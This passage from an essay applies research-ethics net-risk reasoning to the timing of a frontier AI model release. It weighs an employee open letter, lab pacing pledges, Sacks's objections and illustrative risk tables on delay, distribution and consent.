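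A board could deal with this by asking each developer to help make the joint wait possible. A developer might publicly offer to wait if named rivals did the same, and let outsiders check that it kept its word. If the rivals refused, its first premise would be much more believable.

### The pacing letter

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier," which Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) reprints in full. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. In net-risk terms, they wanted governments to make a better comparator available.

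The signers included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By one count that Mowshowitz cites, they made up about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the letter doesn't show what most employees think. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the letter was too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of disaster, the authorities would close it immediately. That is a fair point about the burden of proof. But closing a bridge doesn't prompt a competitor to open an equally dangerous one next to it, and the letter was about that problem.

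Some evidence suggests that a joint wait is possible. On September 12, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Later that month, they signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Governments can also act quickly. In June, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030 at 50%. However, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after the September announcements. Endorsing a slower pace is easy, and it is not yet known whether the companies would keep to it when one of them had a much better model ready to sell.

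Chinese developers might not join such an agreement, but this would support the first premise only if they could release a similar model now. If the closest developer outside the agreement is eight months behind, the American companies can wait six months without being overtaken. They couldn't do this before every release, though, unless the outsiders slowed down too.

### Sacks's objections

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, rejects the idea that the companies need the government's help. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his response to the September announcements. Sacks argues that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so if they don't want superintelligence they can simply "agree not to build it." He says they shouldn't ask for a waiver from antitrust law or for an approval process that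 replaces product liability.

If Sacks is right, companies can already agree to wait together, so a rival is no excuse for going ahead. This is a useful challenge to companies that describe the race as outside their control. But two companies can't bind a third, and an agreement among competitors to hold back their products is the kind of agreement antitrust law exists to examine. Product liability, a company's duty to pay for harm its products cause, is also a poor substitute for testing when the harm could be enormous. A company can't pay more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it from killing 10 million people no more than from causing just enough damage to bankrupt it.

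Amodei's November proposals would require risk assessments and outside audits as well as the waiting period. Sacks called this "regulatory capture," where an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. According to VandeHei and Allen, his reason was that such requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but the many companies that make small custom models can't.

This is a serious objection to a badly drafted law. A $10 million audit would be a trivial expense for a company with billions in revenue but would put a startup out of business. Lawmakers could meet much of the objection by applying the rules only to the most capable models, which small companies rarely build, though this would miss some small models that are also dangerous. The objection also concerns who gains from a rule, which is a separate question from whether the rule would save lives. For example, a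 six-month wait could both protect Anthropic's lead and prevent 3.2 million expected deaths.

The companies' interests are still a good reason not to let them write the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and adds that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. But Karpf points out that Amodei's company is winning the race, and doubts that the industry should police itself. These objections support giving the decision to someone else, but they aren't a reason to abandon the wait.

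### Are cures a direct benefit?

The example counts medical progress as a benefit to the people at risk, which a strict review board might not accept. In a drug trial, the chance that a healthy volunteer will one day need the finished drug counts only as social value, because the drug is still a long way from reaching patients. Cures that scientists find with a new AI model and higher incomes from economic growth would reach people by a similarly long route. However, a user whom the model correctly tells to see a doctor gets a direct benefit.

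If the board counts the cures only as social value, the verdict on releasing now becomes much worse:

| | Cures count as direct benefit | Cures count as social value |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute net risk of releasing now | None | 1 in 1,000 |
| Absolute net risk of releasing later | None | 0.5 in 1,000 |
| Relative net risk of releasing now | 0.4 in 1,000 | 0.5 in 1,000 |

Waiting is better on either view. But on the strict view even the later release needs a justification, and the board has to ask whether the net risk is low enough for anyone to bear. The earlier release carries a risk of 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%, which is 40 times the estimated risk of death in the COVID-19 challenge trial that Steel discusses (0.0025%). The later release carries 20 times the trial's risk. Some living organ donors accept a risk of 0.1%, but they and the trial's volunteers agreed to the risks they took, and most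 of the people a model endangers would never have been asked.

The strict view is sensibly meant to stop researchers from presenting a hope for future patients as a treatment for the person in front of them. But it seems too strict here. If a model lowers someone's chance of dying, it is odd to ignore that benefit just because the cure took several steps to arrive, though the long route is a reason to estimate it cautiously. Likewise, the board shouldn't ignore a death just because the model caused it through several steps.

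Income is harder to count, since the board would need to decide how much money makes up for a given chance of death. It might also matter less to people than you would expect from the growth figures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, rapid progress comes with a 10-year rise in life expectancy and more than a million fewer deaths from certain diseases. Those health benefits are much easier to compare with a risk of death.

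Counting the cures as direct benefits is fair only to people who will get them. Suppose the model reduces risk by 3.5 in 1,000 for the half of the world with good health care, but by only 0.5 in 1,000 for the other half. The average reduction is still 2 in 1,000 and the added risk is still 1 in 1,000 for everyone, so the second half faces a net increase of 0.5 in 1,000.

| | Balance now | Balance after waiting |
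|---|---|---|
| Half with good health care | +2.5 | +2.825 |
| Half with poor health care | −0.5 | −0.025 |

Releasing now gives 4 billion people an absolute net risk of 0.5 in 1,000, or 2 million expected deaths. Averaging the two groups together hides this risk, and waiting removes nearly all of it. A board that assessed the groups separately, as Wendler wanted, would have a stronger case for waiting. It could also ask the developer to help get the cures to poorer countries, which would enhance the benefits as Rid and Wendler recommend.

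### When everyone is exposed

A developer might reply that almost any risk is worth taking when so many people could benefit. Steel's ratio seems to support this, because a trial with a tiny chance of success can pass if enough people stand to gain. In the challenge trial, 36 volunteers bore the risk and up to 8 billion people might have benefited, or more than 200 million for each volunteer.

A frontier release has no such imbalance, because the people who might benefit are also the people at risk. Steel's proposed ratio counts only what remains after each person's own risks and benefits cancel, so when everyone is exposed, population size doesn't affect the verdict. With 80 billion people instead of 8 billion, the model would both save and kill ten times as many. This is an inference from Steel's definitions, since Steel writes about trials and doesn't apply the ratio to AI.

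If the inference is right, the result depends mostly on what releasing now is compared with. Releasing now gives the average person a net benefit compared with never releasing, so there is no net risk to justify. Compared with waiting, it gives the average person a net risk of 0.4 in 1,000, and because the group includes everyone, there is no one else whose benefit could justify that risk.

The ratio becomes relevant again when risks and benefits differ between people. In the example with unequal health care, releasing now causes 2 million expected deaths in the poorer half of the world and saves 10 million people in the richer half, compared with never releasing. The ratio is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2, well under Steel's threshold of 1. But Steel defends that threshold by appealing to the choices of informed volunteers, and people in the poorer half haven't volunteered to take this risk for the benefit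 of the richer half.

Counting future generations might also restore the imbalance. Steel imagines trillions of humans living among the stars, for whose sake even a trial with a tiny chance of success might be worthwhile. This supports releasing the model eventually, but hardly supports releasing it now. People born in 2200 will lose very little if a cure arrives in 2031 instead of 2030, but they will lose everything if a model causes human extinction in the meantime. Counting them therefore strengthens the case for waiting, provided that waiting reduces the chance of extinction.

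### Is research review too cautious?

Some people would reject applying the net-risk test to a frontier model because review boards' standards already lead to deaths, as Steel argues about ceilings on risk that are too low. Boards have a reason to err on the side of caution. A board can be blamed if it approves a study that kills a volunteer, but nobody can identify the patients who died because a treatment arrived a year late. Amodei can name one person who died too early for a cure, his father, whose disease became curable only a few years later.

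The objection is right that delay can kill, and a board that counted only the harm from releasing a model would make bad decisions. The net-risk test also counts the harm from delay. In the example, waiting loses 0.1 in 1,000 of the benefit, which means 800,000 expected deaths. Waiting is still better because releasing now would cause 4 million more expected deaths from the model itself. With some other figures, the test recommends releasing now.

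Steel's criticism is also about research on consenting adults. A board that makes a developer wait is overriding a company's choice to put other people at risk, rather than a volunteer's choice to take part. Some of the people put at risk would no doubt choose the earlier release, especially if they were dying of something the model might cure. Early access for patients and medical researchers would help them without exposing everyone else to a full release.

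Small-scale testing takes time but can save lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that without it, hundreds or thousands of patients might receive a harmful treatment before anyone realized it was harmful. A popular AI model can reach a hundred million people in less time than many clinical trials take to recruit participants.

The critics' complaint would be justified if a board required, out of habit, six months of testing before every release. Once testing stops finding problems that the developer can fix, each further month loses some of the benefit without removing any risk, and people die because of the delay.
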